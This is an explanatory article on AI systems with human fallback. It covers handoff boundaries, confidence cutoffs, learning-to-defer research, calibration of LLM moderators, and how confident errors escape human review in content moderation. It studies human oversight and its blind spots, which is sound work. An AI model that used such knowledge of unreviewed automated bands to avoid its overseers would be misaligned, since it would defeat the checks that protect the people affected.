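# Partial automation with human fallback: how the handoff boundary affects the quality of oversight

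## What partial automation with human fallback is

In partial automation with human fallback, an AI system handles some of a service's cases from start to finish and people handle the rest. Call centers use versions of it for phone calls, drive-thru restaurants for orders, fraud desks for payments, and content moderation teams for social media posts, often because they have more cases than their staff can handle. The handoff boundary is the rule that determines which cases the AI finishes alone and which go to a person. The human fallback is the group of people who take the cases the AI does not finish, or who take over when it fails.

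Any such rule splits the work into an automated band, the cases the AI decides with no person looking at them, and the handed-over cases, which go to a person. Companies usually give heavy weight to cost and waiting times when deciding where to put the split, but the choice also determines which of the AI's mistakes a person will ever see and how well placed that person is to deal with them. It therefore affects human oversight, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system's behavior.

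### Four ways to draw the boundary

The simplest boundaries depend on the time of day. In November 2026 a British company launched an AI phone line that takes tenants' repair calls for councils and housing associations outside office hours. According to *AI phone system handles tenant repairs for housing providers* (Loc, 2026), the line answers at once, gives safety advice and forwards a report to the on-call team within seconds. The team still deals with the repair, but it starts from the AI's report, so if the system mistook a burst pipe for a dripping tap, the team would be told about a dripping tap. According to *A Bold Leap into AI and a Quick Course Correction*, from a United Nations University (UNU) center, Taco Bell has considered using voice AI at off-peak times and staff during busy hours.

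Other services divide the work by type of query. The emergency communications center for Salt Lake County, Utah, receives about 850,000 calls a year, of which about 600,000 are not emergencies. Officials estimate that about 70% of those are routine questions, such as what the office hours are or how to file a police report. That is about 420,000 calls a year, roughly half of the center's total. KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line* reported in October 2026 that the center planned to put an AI agent on its non-emergency lines from December 4 and leave 911 to trained dispatchers. Under this kind of rule, callers do the first sorting when they choose which number to dial. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* reported that the AI at an Indiana center with a similar split took more than 35,000 calls within months.

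A boundary can also depend on the confidence score that many AI systems attach to each output, which is meant to reflect how likely the output is to be right. The operator picks a cutoff, and outputs that score below it go to a person before anyone acts on them. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing companies' AI systems, recommends a rule of this form. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) describes a standard example, fraud detection, in which automated screening clears routine transactions and forwards uncertain ones to human analysts. This approach depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right. If a well-calibrated system gives a thousand transactions a score of 0.95, it classifies about 950 of them correctly. If calibration is poor, the analysts get the wrong transactions wherever the operator puts the cutoff.

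Finally, something that happens during the interaction can trigger a handoff after the AI has begun to handle the case. This is called an escalation. In Salt Lake County's system, which also divides calls by query type, the agent connects a caller on the non-emergency line to a live dispatcher if the caller describes an emergency. The center's director, Ivan Whitaker, told KSL that the AI is "set very sensitive" to this. In customer service, the trigger may be an answer that failed to solve the problem or a customer's request for a human. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025), a design proposal for AI agents that predict their own failures, argues that the system should start the handoff itself, before a frustrated user has to ask repeatedly, and that the person taking over should receive a summary of the conversation and of everything the AI has tried. The summary matters because an escalated case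 already has a history, and the customer is often annoyed by then.

### Approval, advice and appeal

Three other arrangements resemble partial automation with human fallback. In the first, a person approves every output before it takes effect. Amazon's *Bedrock Agents*, a platform for building AI agents, offers a confirmation step for the actions an agent proposes. If every action needs confirmation, none goes through automatically. The volume of approvals can lead to what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", in which users who must keep approving an agent's prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise finds approval of each action already under strain, and cites Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Following that advice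 would mean moving from universal approval to partial automation, since the remaining actions would take effect without human review.

Universal approval is also different from handing everything over. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), a theoretical treatment of when AI answers are safe to release, points out that an organization can always meet its quality requirement by escalating every task to human experts, because it then releases no AI answers. It also automates nothing. The interesting problem is how much of the work the AI can finish while the requirement still holds. (Whether the experts' own answers are any good is a separate matter, and most of the trouble with human fallback lies there.)

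An AI can also advise a person who decides every case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw a model's score while making decisions. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them, because participants anchored on the score, shifting their own estimates toward it. In practice, a case handed over to a human fallback often comes with the AI's proposed answer, so the worker who takes it is also being advised and is in the same position as those participants.

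With full automation and appeal afterwards, people get involved only once someone complains about the result. *Who’s taking your fast food order?* (Sataua, 2026) describes a similar case. Alex Susskind, a Cornell professor who studies restaurant operations, phoned a pizzeria to order one large pizza, half pepperoni and half plain. The AI phone assistant kept saying he wanted two pizzas, however often he corrected it. He found no easy way to reach a person and eventually went to the restaurant, where employees told him about a bug that they later fixed. People dealt with the error only because he reported it in person.

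A remote worker who silently corrects the orders an AI takes is harder to classify. At a drive-thru, a customer may talk to a synthetic voice while a worker in another building, whom the customer never hears, fixes the order before the kitchen sees it. Presto, a vendor of drive-thru voice systems, relied on off-site workers of this sort. The classification depends on which orders the worker checks, not on whether the customer hears the worker. If the worker follows every order and steps in where needed, the automated band is empty and this is approval of every output, even if nine orders in ten pass unchanged. If the software calls the worker only when its confidence drops, this is partial automation with a confidence boundary, and the orders that raise no call are the automated band.

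The silence does affect the intervention rate, the share of cases in which a person steps in, because the rate depends on which people are counted. Suppose the remote worker follows 100 orders and corrects 15, and the restaurant's crew never touches any of them. The rate is 0% for the crew and 15% with the remote worker included, though a person attended to all 100. Published figures usually count restaurant staff. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reports that the burger chain's voice AI takes 1.1 million orders a month and that orders needing crew intervention have fallen by half since January. It also cites mystery shoppers at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's, who saw the AI complete 40% of the orders they observed without employee intervention, double the previous year's rate. A reported intervention rate can fall because the AI has improved, but it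 would also fall if the work had moved to people who aren't counted.

### Finishing cases and catching mistakes

People behind a handoff boundary finish the cases the AI cannot and catch the AI's mistakes, two jobs that are easy to confuse. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (2026) sets out a related pair of terms from the oversight literature. A human "in the loop" intervenes directly, and a human "on the loop" supervises. Fallback staff are in the loop for the cases handed to them. They may also be on the loop for the cases the AI completes itself, if they have the means and time to supervise them, and otherwise they are outside the loop for those cases.

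A boundary can work well for one job, getting doubtful cases reviewed, and badly for the other, catching the AI's errors overall. In an invented example, a bank's system screens 1,000 payments. It settles the 800 it is most confident about and passes the other 200 to analysts, along with its own verdicts. The system is wrong on 60 of the 200 and 20 of the 800. The analysts correct 54 of the 60, so their detection rate (the share of the AI's errors put before a reviewer that the reviewer catches) is 90%. But the bank catches only 54 of all 80 errors, or 67.5%. Perfect analysts would raise that only to 75%, because the other 20 errors are in the payments the system was most confident about, which nobody reviews.

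Salt Lake County's division by query type frees dispatchers for 911 calls, as intended, but it has a form of the same weakness. The handoff trigger works only if the AI agent detects its own failure. Unless the center reviews recordings, no dispatcher will know about a non-emergency caller who got wrong information, or one whose emergency the agent failed to recognize.

Two common ways to make up for this are random audits and seeded tests. In a random audit, people review randomly chosen cases from the automated band, which uncovers some of the hidden errors and gives an estimate of how many there are. In a seeded test, a manager places a case with a known answer in a reviewer's queue to measure how well the reviewer detects errors. Because the two methods measure different things, neither can replace the other. Both take staff time, and too much auditing can reverse the imbalance. If a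 bank's analysts spend the day auditing cleared payments, customers with blocked payments will be left waiting.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry that automation leaves people with a job they cannot do well is decades older than present-day AI. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial plants where a control system runs the process and an operator monitors it. When the process goes wrong, the operator takes over or calls someone more experienced. Bainbridge observed that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate.

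Both parts of the operator's remaining job, taking over and monitoring, are difficult. Taking over requires manual skill and knowledge of the process, and both fade without use. It also requires more skill than usual, because the operator takes over when something is wrong with the process. The operator must also know what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but somebody who must act at once has no time to do that. Monitoring is difficult partly because attention lapses. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to check those decisions.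 Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

Not all of this applies to a call center. A plant runs one continuous process, whereas a call center handles separate cases, and a worker who takes handed-over calls all day is not passively monitoring a system. Bainbridge acknowledged that operators who deal with frequent alarms get a good deal of practice through their ordinary work. Her argument that skills fade should therefore matter most where handoffs are rare, and matter more as the AI improves. Her remark that automation can make the difficult parts of a task harder by taking away the easy parts fits a busy call center better. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument about fading skill to AI agents and claim that prolonged use erodes the capacities that oversight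 requires. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and they describe some of that evidence as early.

The argument involves three distinct failures. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag. Losing track of the situation means not knowing the current state of a case when it is time to act, which can happen even to someone whose skills are fresh. Skill loss is a decline in unaided ability when the AI does the work that used to give practice. These failures need different remedies. For example, a good summary of a customer conversation helps a worker who has lost track of it, but not one who no longer knows how to solve the customer's problem.

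### Four questions about a boundary

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts the view that oversight is effective when people can detect wrong or inadequate outputs and intervene appropriately to prevent harm. For a service with a handoff boundary, this depends on whether errors reach a person, and whether that person judges them well, has time to act, and keeps the necessary skills over time.

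Faas and colleagues also cite a partly overlapping list of requirements from Sterz and coauthors. An effective overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a problem, command of their faculties (no exhaustion, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. None of these helps with an error that stays in the automated band, where the overseer never sees it, so the first question is whether the case reaches the overseer.

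An error that reaches a person may still get through if they rubber-stamp the AI's output, approving it without a check that could have changed the result. Automation bias is one cause of rubber-stamping. Management can be another, because workers who lose standing for every slow case have a reason to agree with the machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes among its oversight principles that overriding the system should not harm a worker's career under a throughput metric, which is a target for the number of cases a worker completes.

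Time limits what even a willing reviewer can do. Faas and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check the points an AI had awarded on two exercises with 41 student answers each, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. The researchers ran the workshops to gather ideas for better interfaces, not to measure how many errors people miss, but 15 seconds is too short to read an answer carefully. On a live call, the reviewer also has to respond before the caller loses patience.

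Problems with skill take the longest of the four to appear. When a company first gives part of its work to an AI, the people who handle the remaining cases used to do all of the work, and they can draw on that experience for years. Bainbridge noticed this in the plants of her day, where former manual operators were monitoring the new systems. She wrote that those systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

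## Setting a confidence threshold

A service that divides cases by confidence needs a score below which a person takes over. The standard method for choosing it comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which studies pattern recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Chow's rule gives each rejection a fixed cost and rejects an input when the expected cost of classifying it is higher. In a service with human fallback, a rejected case goes to a reviewer, so the cost of rejection is the reviewer's time plus the cost of any mistakes they make.

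### The basic rule

Let *e* be the probability that the AI's answer to a case is wrong, *h* the probability that a reviewer's answer is wrong, *C* the cost of an error and *r* the cost of a review. Leaving the case to the AI costs *eC* on average, and handing it over costs *r* + *hC*. The operator should hand the case over when

*eC* > *r* + *hC*, which is the same as *e* > *r*/*C* + *h*.

Suppose that at a fraud desk an error costs $10, a review costs $0.50 and analysts err on 6% of cases. Sending a payment to an analyst costs $0.50 plus an average of $0.60 in analysts' mistakes, or $1.10. Accepting the AI's answer costs more than that on average when its probability of error is above 11%. So if its confidence scores are calibrated, analysts should review every payment that scores below 0.89.

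If the analysts err on 12% of cases, the cost of handing over rises to $1.70 and the cutoff to 17%, so the AI handles more payments alone. For a payment with a 15% chance of an AI error, an analyst is still slightly safer, but the difference is worth only $0.30 and the review costs $0.50. A company that lets its reviewers' work deteriorate, through poor tools or rushed shifts, can therefore use the same formula to justify sending them fewer payments.

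Higher stakes lower the cutoff, but only to a point. With 6% reviewer error, the cutoff is 7% if an error costs $50 and 6.1% if it costs $500. It never falls below 6%, because under that level the AI is more reliable than the analyst and a review makes the expected result worse. (The formula assumes that the analyst's answer replaces the AI's. An analyst who combined the two well could be more accurate than either.)

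Many operators have a fixed number of staff and no agreed value for the loss from an error. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that the same form of rule is still optimal. They compared an operator who knows the loss from handing over a case with one who caps the error rate in the automated band and one who must automate a minimum share of cases. All three should sort cases by expected loss, automate those below a cutoff and hand over the rest, but the cutoff differs between them. When the number of reviews is fixed, this rule works because if a person were reviewing one case while the AI decided a riskier one, swapping the two would reduce expected errors without adding work.

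A fixed review budget also implies a price per review. Say the fraud desk can review 200 of every 1,000 payments, and the least risky of those 200 has a 20% chance of error. Reviewing it costs $0.50 and saves $1.40 in expected errors. Reviewing payments with error probabilities between 11% and 20% would also save more than it costs, but the desk lacks the time, so by its own figures it is understaffed.

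### Two cutoffs for a yes/no decision

False positives and false negatives often do different amounts of harm. Suppose a platform's AI estimates *p*, the probability that a post breaks the rules. Suppose also that a wrongful removal counts as a loss of 4 units, a missed violation as 10, and a review as 1, and that reviewers are always right. The expected loss is then 4(1 − *p*) for removing the post, 10*p* for leaving it up, and 1 for reviewing it.

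Removal has a lower expected loss than review when 4(1 − *p*) < 1, which happens when *p* is above 0.75. Leaving the post up has a lower expected loss than review when 10*p* < 1, which happens when *p* is below 0.10. The platform should remove posts above 0.75, leave up posts below 0.10 and have people review those in between.

Without reviewers, the platform would use a single cutoff at *p* = 4/14, or about 0.29, where the two kinds of error have the same expected cost. That cost is about 2.86, which is the most a review can be worth. If reviews cost more than that, the band would disappear.

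When both kinds of error carry the same penalty, the cutoffs are symmetric. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for when human review carries a fraction *c* of that penalty. The classifier answers yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − *c*, answers no if it is below *c*, and sends the case to review if it is in between. If *c* is 0.2, true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to a yes because both are above 0.8, so the scores have to be accurate near the cutoffs but can be quite rough elsewhere.

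Imperfect reviewers narrow the band here too. If the platform's reviewers are wrong 10% of the time in both directions, a review costs 1 unit plus 10% of the cost of whichever error is possible, or 1.4 + 0.6*p* on average. The band then shrinks from 0.10–0.75 to about 0.15–0.57. Most of the change is at the top, where the platform now automatically removes many posts that it would previously have sent to reviewers.

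In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) show how an operator with a limited review budget can choose cutoffs for the two-cutoff rule. They tested 900 pairs of cutoffs on simulated sets of 10,000 cases, repeating each test 100 times. For each amount of human review, they recorded the best attainable F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged cases that are real positives with the share of real positives that the system finds. When the AI's scores clustered evenly near 0 and 1, reviewing 20% of cases gave an F1 of about 0.93, and further review improved it less and less.

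That figure depends heavily on the scores Muric and Minton assumed. In the simulated high-scoring cluster, the average score is about 0.88, so even the cases that look clear are wrong about one time in eight. The system also needed much more review when most scores were low than when most were high. They attribute this to lower confidence, but the two sets of scores are mirror images, and a score of 0.1 indicates as much confidence as one of 0.9. A better explanation is that F1 doesn't count correct negatives, so the same number of errors lowers it more when positives are rare.

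They also applied the method to their company's own software for matching records that refer to the same entity. They estimated an F1 above 0.985 with people reviewing fewer than 3% of pairs. But they had no correct answers to check against, and calculated F1 by assuming that the scores were calibrated and the reviewers made no mistakes. The estimate therefore rests on the software's own confidence scores. Overconfident scores would make it too high, and the calculation would not show the error.

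### Learning where people do better

The basic rule uses a single error rate for reviewers, but reviewers are usually good at some cases and bad at others. Suppose the AI has a 15% chance of error on each of two payments, and analysts err on 3% of payments like the first and 14% of payments like the second. If each error costs $10, reviewing the first payment saves $1.20 on average and reviewing the second saves $0.10, but an 11% cutoff sends both to a person.

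In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed an alternative called learning to defer. The router, which assigns each case to the AI or a person, trains on people's past decisions as well as the correct answers, so it can learn where people do better than the model. A router that uses only the model's uncertainty can't learn this. In their example, such a router would send every melanoma that lacks pigment to a doctor because the model is bad at recognizing them, even if the doctor is worse. Madras and colleagues proved that Chow-style rejection is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's loss is the same on every case.

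The researchers tested the idea on records of criminal defendants and of patients. They simulated the reviewers with neural networks that had information the main model lacked. In one test, they made the reviewers unreliable for one subgroup, such as younger defendants, by flipping 30% of the reviewers' decisions about it, which left the reviewers less accurate overall than the model. On the defendants' data, the system that learned to defer was more accurate at every deferral rate than one that deferred based on its own uncertainty, and its best versions outperformed both the model and the reviewers working alone. It did this by sending reviewers more cases from the subgroup they were good at. A pair of cutoffs on the model's score can't make that adjustment, because it treats any two cases with the same score alike.

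In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed that the earlier training objective does not reliably lead to the ideal rule for routing cases. If all errors count equally and the effort of review is ignored, that rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. They devised an objective that does lead to this rule, given enough data. Training the classifier and router together also lets a small model concentrate on the cases that won't go to a person. In 200 simulations with simple linear models, joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than estimating the model's and the expert's confidence separately and comparing them.

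The gains were smaller on more realistic data. In a test with crowdworkers' labels for small images, the learned router reached 96.3% accuracy, against 95.1% for the confidence comparison. But the router sent people 48% of the images instead of 21%, more than doubling their work for a gain of 1.2 points. An average annotator labeling every image was right 95.2% of the time.

A handoff boundary can make a service less fair than either its AI or its reviewers. This happened in a test on tweets, again with simulated reviewers. The classifier's rate of wrongly flagging tweets as hateful or offensive was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. The researchers had designed the reviewers to be equally accurate on both groups, and their gap was only 3 points. When the confidence comparison divided the tweets between the classifier and the reviewers,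 the gap for the whole system grew to 45 points. Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not do significantly better on this measure.

Both of these papers assume one reviewer with unlimited time. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes how later researchers extended the method to several experts. If one analyst is better than everyone else, a router that always picks the person most likely to be right will send that analyst every case. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), Alves, Leitão and colleagues, most of them at the fraud detection company Feedzai, present a system that avoids this. The system estimates how likely the AI and each analyst are to get a case right, then assigns a whole batch of cases, such as a day's alerts, to minimize the total cost of errors within each analyst's workload limit.

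The system allows false alarms and missed frauds to have different costs. It can also be trained with only one analyst's past decision per case, whereas earlier methods for teams needed every analyst's decision on every case, and few companies have such records. In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

Alves and colleagues also object to training the classifier and router together, because a classifier that has learned to neglect the cases people usually take will do badly on them when those people are unavailable. In human fallback the AI may have to cover for absent staff, which is a good reason to train the two separately even if the router is somewhat less efficient. Methods that adapt to changes in the experts are recent. Montreuil (2026) lists them as ongoing work in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*,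 and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites several new papers on varying experts and on controlling workload. The experiments above show that a router can exploit stable differences in skill, but none of them used live reviewers, so they don't show whether those differences stay stable at work.

### Calibration and ranking

A cutoff based on costs requires calibrated scores. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed using a separate cutoff for each class. A common way to calibrate scores today is temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-odds by a single number fitted on cases with known answers. Dividing by 3 turns a confidence of 0.99 into 0.82, 0.95 into 0.73 and 0.80 into 0.61.

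All three scores fall, but their order stays the same. An operator who reviews everything below 0.89 would review one of these cases before the rescaling and all three after it. An operator with time for only one review would pick the same case both times. So rescaling can correct how many cases a cost-based cutoff sends to people, but when the number of reviews is fixed, it does not change which cases they review.

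When errors have different costs, however, rescaling the scores can change which case a reviewer should take first. Using the platform's costs from earlier, suppose one post has a violation score of 0.95 and another has 0.01. Removing the first has an expected cost of 0.20 and leaving up the second has an expected cost of 0.10, so a reviewer with time for one post should take the first. Dividing the logits by 3 changes the scores to about 0.73 and 0.18, which keeps their order, but the expected costs become 1.09 and 1.78, so the reviewer should now take the second.

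When all errors are equally serious, the choice of cases to hand off improves only if the ranking does, meaning that wrong answers more often get lower confidence than right ones. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured calibration and ranking separately for AI content moderators. Hu combined seven public safety benchmarks into about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and had each model either flag or leave each item. The main test covered six small, open-weight, general-purpose language models, all well behind the leading ones by late 2026. Confidence was the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer.

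| Model | Calibration error | Error rate with no review | Error rate in the automated half | Share of errors that reach people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 20.5% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 25.5% | 12.0% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 46.4% | 33.2% | 64% |

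Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The last two columns assume that people review the half of the items with the lowest confidence, and the last column is calculated from the two error rates before it. If people reviewed a random half instead, they would see 50% of the errors.

OLMo has almost the lowest calibration error in the table but the worst ranking. People who reviewed half of its decisions would still not see 38% of its errors. All six models were overconfident. Temperature scaling reduced their calibration error by factors of 2.8 to 6.0 but did not change the last three columns.

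Hu also asked the models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For all six, stated confidence was better calibrated than the answer probabilities but worse at separating wrong answers from right ones. An operator who chose by calibration alone would therefore send reviewers a worse selection of cases. Some operators can use only stated confidence because the provider does not reveal the answer probabilities, as with GPT-5.4 mini, one of three further models Hu ran for comparison.

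The models also erred in opposite directions. Llama flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo missed 54% of harmful ones. Four models built for moderation raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose average and were better calibrated, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 35% and 50% of harmful items. Neither rescaling nor a different review cutoff changes these tendencies in the models' own answers.

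### Predicting the model's mistakes

One way to get a better ranking is to train a second model to predict when the first is wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, did this for content moderation at Zefr, a company that checks online content for advertisers. Their second model is a simple regression that uses the language model's answer probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether it chose one of two special answers, one for insufficient evidence and one for cases the policy doesn't clearly cover. These answers also help with routing, because a senior reviewer can handle a case with insufficient evidence, but a gap in the policy has to go to someone who can rewrite the policy.

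The researchers tested nine language models on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, and seven of the nine on 1,680 English texts. They compared the second model with cutoffs on single measures of confidence. On the texts, the second model lowered the reported cost for all seven language models. For GPT-4o mini, escalations fell from 331 to 148 in a test of about 900 decisions, and the reported cost fell from $132 under the best simple cutoff to $38. With no review, the cost was $127. Results on the videos were mixed, with no saving for three of the nine models.

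The dollar figures overstate the savings. The cost formula adds the cost of every error the system misses and also subtracts the cost of an error each time a reviewer catches one, so it counts the benefit of a catch twice. The text test contained 150 errors, which puts the cost of an error at about $0.85, and the researchers set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of that, or $0.54. The 148 reviews alone therefore cost $80, more than twice the reported total. Reviews and missed errors together come to roughly $120, only slightly less than the cost of never reviewing.

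The basic rule explains why the true saving is so small. Even with perfect reviewers, a review that costs 64% as much as an error is worthwhile only if the AI's answer has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. Few answers are that doubtful. At the fraud desk above, by comparison, a review cost only 5% as much as an error.

The reduction in workload doesn't depend on the accounting, but some of it came from letting more errors through without human review. The published accuracy scores imply that about 105 of GPT-4o mini's 150 errors were escalated to people, compared with about 117 under the best simple cutoff. The effect was larger for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on the videos. Escalations fell from 90 to 20 and the reported cost from $51 to $40, but the number of errors escalated also fell, from more than 20 out of 45 to about 8. A router that minimizes cost will reduce oversight in this way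 whenever reviews are expensive compared with the price the operator puts on errors.

### Costs, inputs and reviewers that change

The cost assigned to an error is often a guess. Zefr estimated it from the customers it expected to lose, which leaves out the harm to a person whose post disappears or a child who sees a violent video. Bachar and colleagues acknowledge that real costs vary with the severity of the case, but their model keeps them fixed. At the fraud desk, halving the estimated cost of an error to $5 raises the cutoff from 11% to 16%.

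An operator can set a threshold without naming a price. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that sets two limits on the share of cases the classifier abstains on, then finds the cutoffs that best separate the two classes. But limits on review also imply a price, as the understaffed fraud desk showed, and an operator who never calculates it is less likely to notice that it is unreasonable.

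The rule also depends on future cases resembling those used to set the cutoff. If a new type of fraud gets high confidence scores as a legitimate payment, both calibration and ranking fail for it, and analysts get no warning because the number of cases handed to them doesn't rise (the section on content moderation returns to such unreviewed errors). If new cases get low scores instead, a fixed cutoff sends the analysts more cases than they can handle, and the operator may start adjusting the cutoff to the size of the backlog. Small changes to the software can have similar effects. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the prompt, the dominant type of error reversed in 4 of 12 tests. After an edit like that, the operator would need to set the cutoff again.

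Finally, the calculation has to use the reviewers' error rate on the cases they actually get, which can change with the rule that selects those cases. Suppose the fraud desk measured its 6% error rate on ordinary payments, but analysts err on 12% of the doubtful ones that the AI hands over. The desk will keep its cutoff at 11% when it should be 17%. A payment with a 13% chance of an AI error will then go to an analyst at an expected cost of $1.70, compared with $1.30 if it were left to the AI.

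## Content moderation and the errors no person sees

Large social media platforms apply the two-cutoff rule to more cases than any other kind of service. Most of the posts they handle automatically stay up. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), users posted hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in that quarter, and the company removed less than 1% of them.

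### The route of one post

Suppose someone uploads a video offering prescription pills for sale. A small, fast classifier scores it within seconds. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) explains that running a large language model on every post is often too slow and expensive. Platforms therefore tend to save these models for sarcasm, cultural references and other cases that small classifiers handle poorly. If the final score is above the removal cutoff, the platform removes the video, perhaps before anyone has watched it. If the score is below the review cutoff, the video stays up. If the score is between the two cutoffs, the video joins a queue for human reviewers.

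Platforms commonly rank that queue by the severity of the suspected violation and the number of people likely to see the post. A pill advertisement with 200 views can wait behind a suicide threat, or behind a milder post with a million views. The ranking therefore acts as another cutoff, which shifts with the number of reviewers working that day. A user report can bring a low-scoring video back into the queue, and the uploader can appeal if the platform removes it.

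Different people control these cutoffs. Executives and policy staff set the removal cutoff largely by deciding whether they would rather remove content wrongly or miss a violation. The review cutoff depends more on the budget for reviewers and on how much the company wants to avoid errors. Lawmakers have the most influence over appeals. In the European Union, platforms must accept appeals for at least six months after a decision.

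### How confident errors escape correction

Reviewers mostly see posts that the classifier can't label with confidence. A video selling pills may score 0.02 and stay up without review if it uses slang that wasn't in the classifier's training data. A news report about pill addiction that uses familiar drug terms may score 0.98 and be removed, also without review.

Developers also use reviewers' decisions as a main source of correct answers for retraining and testing the classifier. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) described human review as necessary for training its systems and as a check that improves their accuracy. Each quarter, its reviewers cleared millions of videos that the software had flagged. The software learned from those corrections, but it got no corrections for videos it had never flagged unless somebody reported them.

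If these two premises hold, retraining improves the classifier on borderline posts but leaves many of its confident errors in place. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where the correct answer is available only for cases that an earlier decision selected.

The same selection makes the system look more accurate than it is. Suppose software makes a million decisions and gets 5,000 wrong, an error rate of 0.5%. It wrongly removes 1,000 posts and wrongly leaves up 4,000. Appeals uncover 150 of the wrongful removals, and user reports uncover 850 of the missed violations. A company that counts only the errors it has found will calculate an error rate of 0.1%, one-fifth of the true figure. If appeals become harder to file, the calculated rate will fall further.

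Corrections to borderline posts can also fix confident errors that resemble them, which weakens the argument somewhat. If a few videos with the new pill slang land in the review queue, the classifier may learn the slang and catch the others. Developers often choose uncertain cases for labeling because each label improves the model more. Errors are therefore most likely to last when nothing similar reaches the queue, as with errors in a language with few reviewers or errors caused by a software bug.

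Companies can also get labels without reviewers. Kath and colleagues describe language models that label raw data at scale, which would include posts that no person has seen. But the research they survey found that some models labeled too few posts as abusive and others too many, depending on how their developers had trained them. If the labeling model makes the same mistake as the classifier, its label will confirm the error. Asking a model to reason step by step may not help. When Bachar and colleagues tried this at Zefr, it inflated the models' confidence and worsened their calibration, which could put more errors in the automated band.

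### What appeals reveal

We might expect people whose posts are wrongly removed to complain, and YouTube's experience in 2020 is a good test of this. The pandemic had sent its reviewers home, so the company could either remove only what its remaining reviewers could handle or let the software remove more on its own. It chose to rely more on the software, knowing that some harmless videos would be removed too. In the second quarter it removed slightly more than 11.4 million videos, nearly double the previous quarter's number, according to The Jakarta Post's *YouTube video removals soar as software enforces rules* (2020). For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube accepted a lower level of accuracy, and removals more than tripled.

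The change did show up in appeals. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reported that the number of appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000 and that YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos. YouTube said the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%.

However, they gave only a vague idea of how many removals were wrong, because uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of them. The reinstated videos amount to 1.4% of all removals, which is roughly a minimum for the error rate. If the removals that nobody appealed had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would have been about 5.7 million wrongful removals, 35 times the number reinstated. The true number was probably well below that, because uploaders with a good case are more likely to appeal. YouTube also issued no strikes, or formal penalties, for most videos removed without human review,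 which was fairer to uploaders but gave them less reason to appeal.

Later figures are much larger but have the same limitation. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users in the EU appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and finds 45.3 million decided complaints, 39% of which led to a full or partial reversal. Both rates cover only contested decisions. The rate looks much lower when the denominator is all removals. Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* reports that TikTok removed 204.5 million videos in the third quarter of 2025, 186.6 million (91%) of them through automation,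 and later reinstated 8.95 million, or 4.4% of the total.

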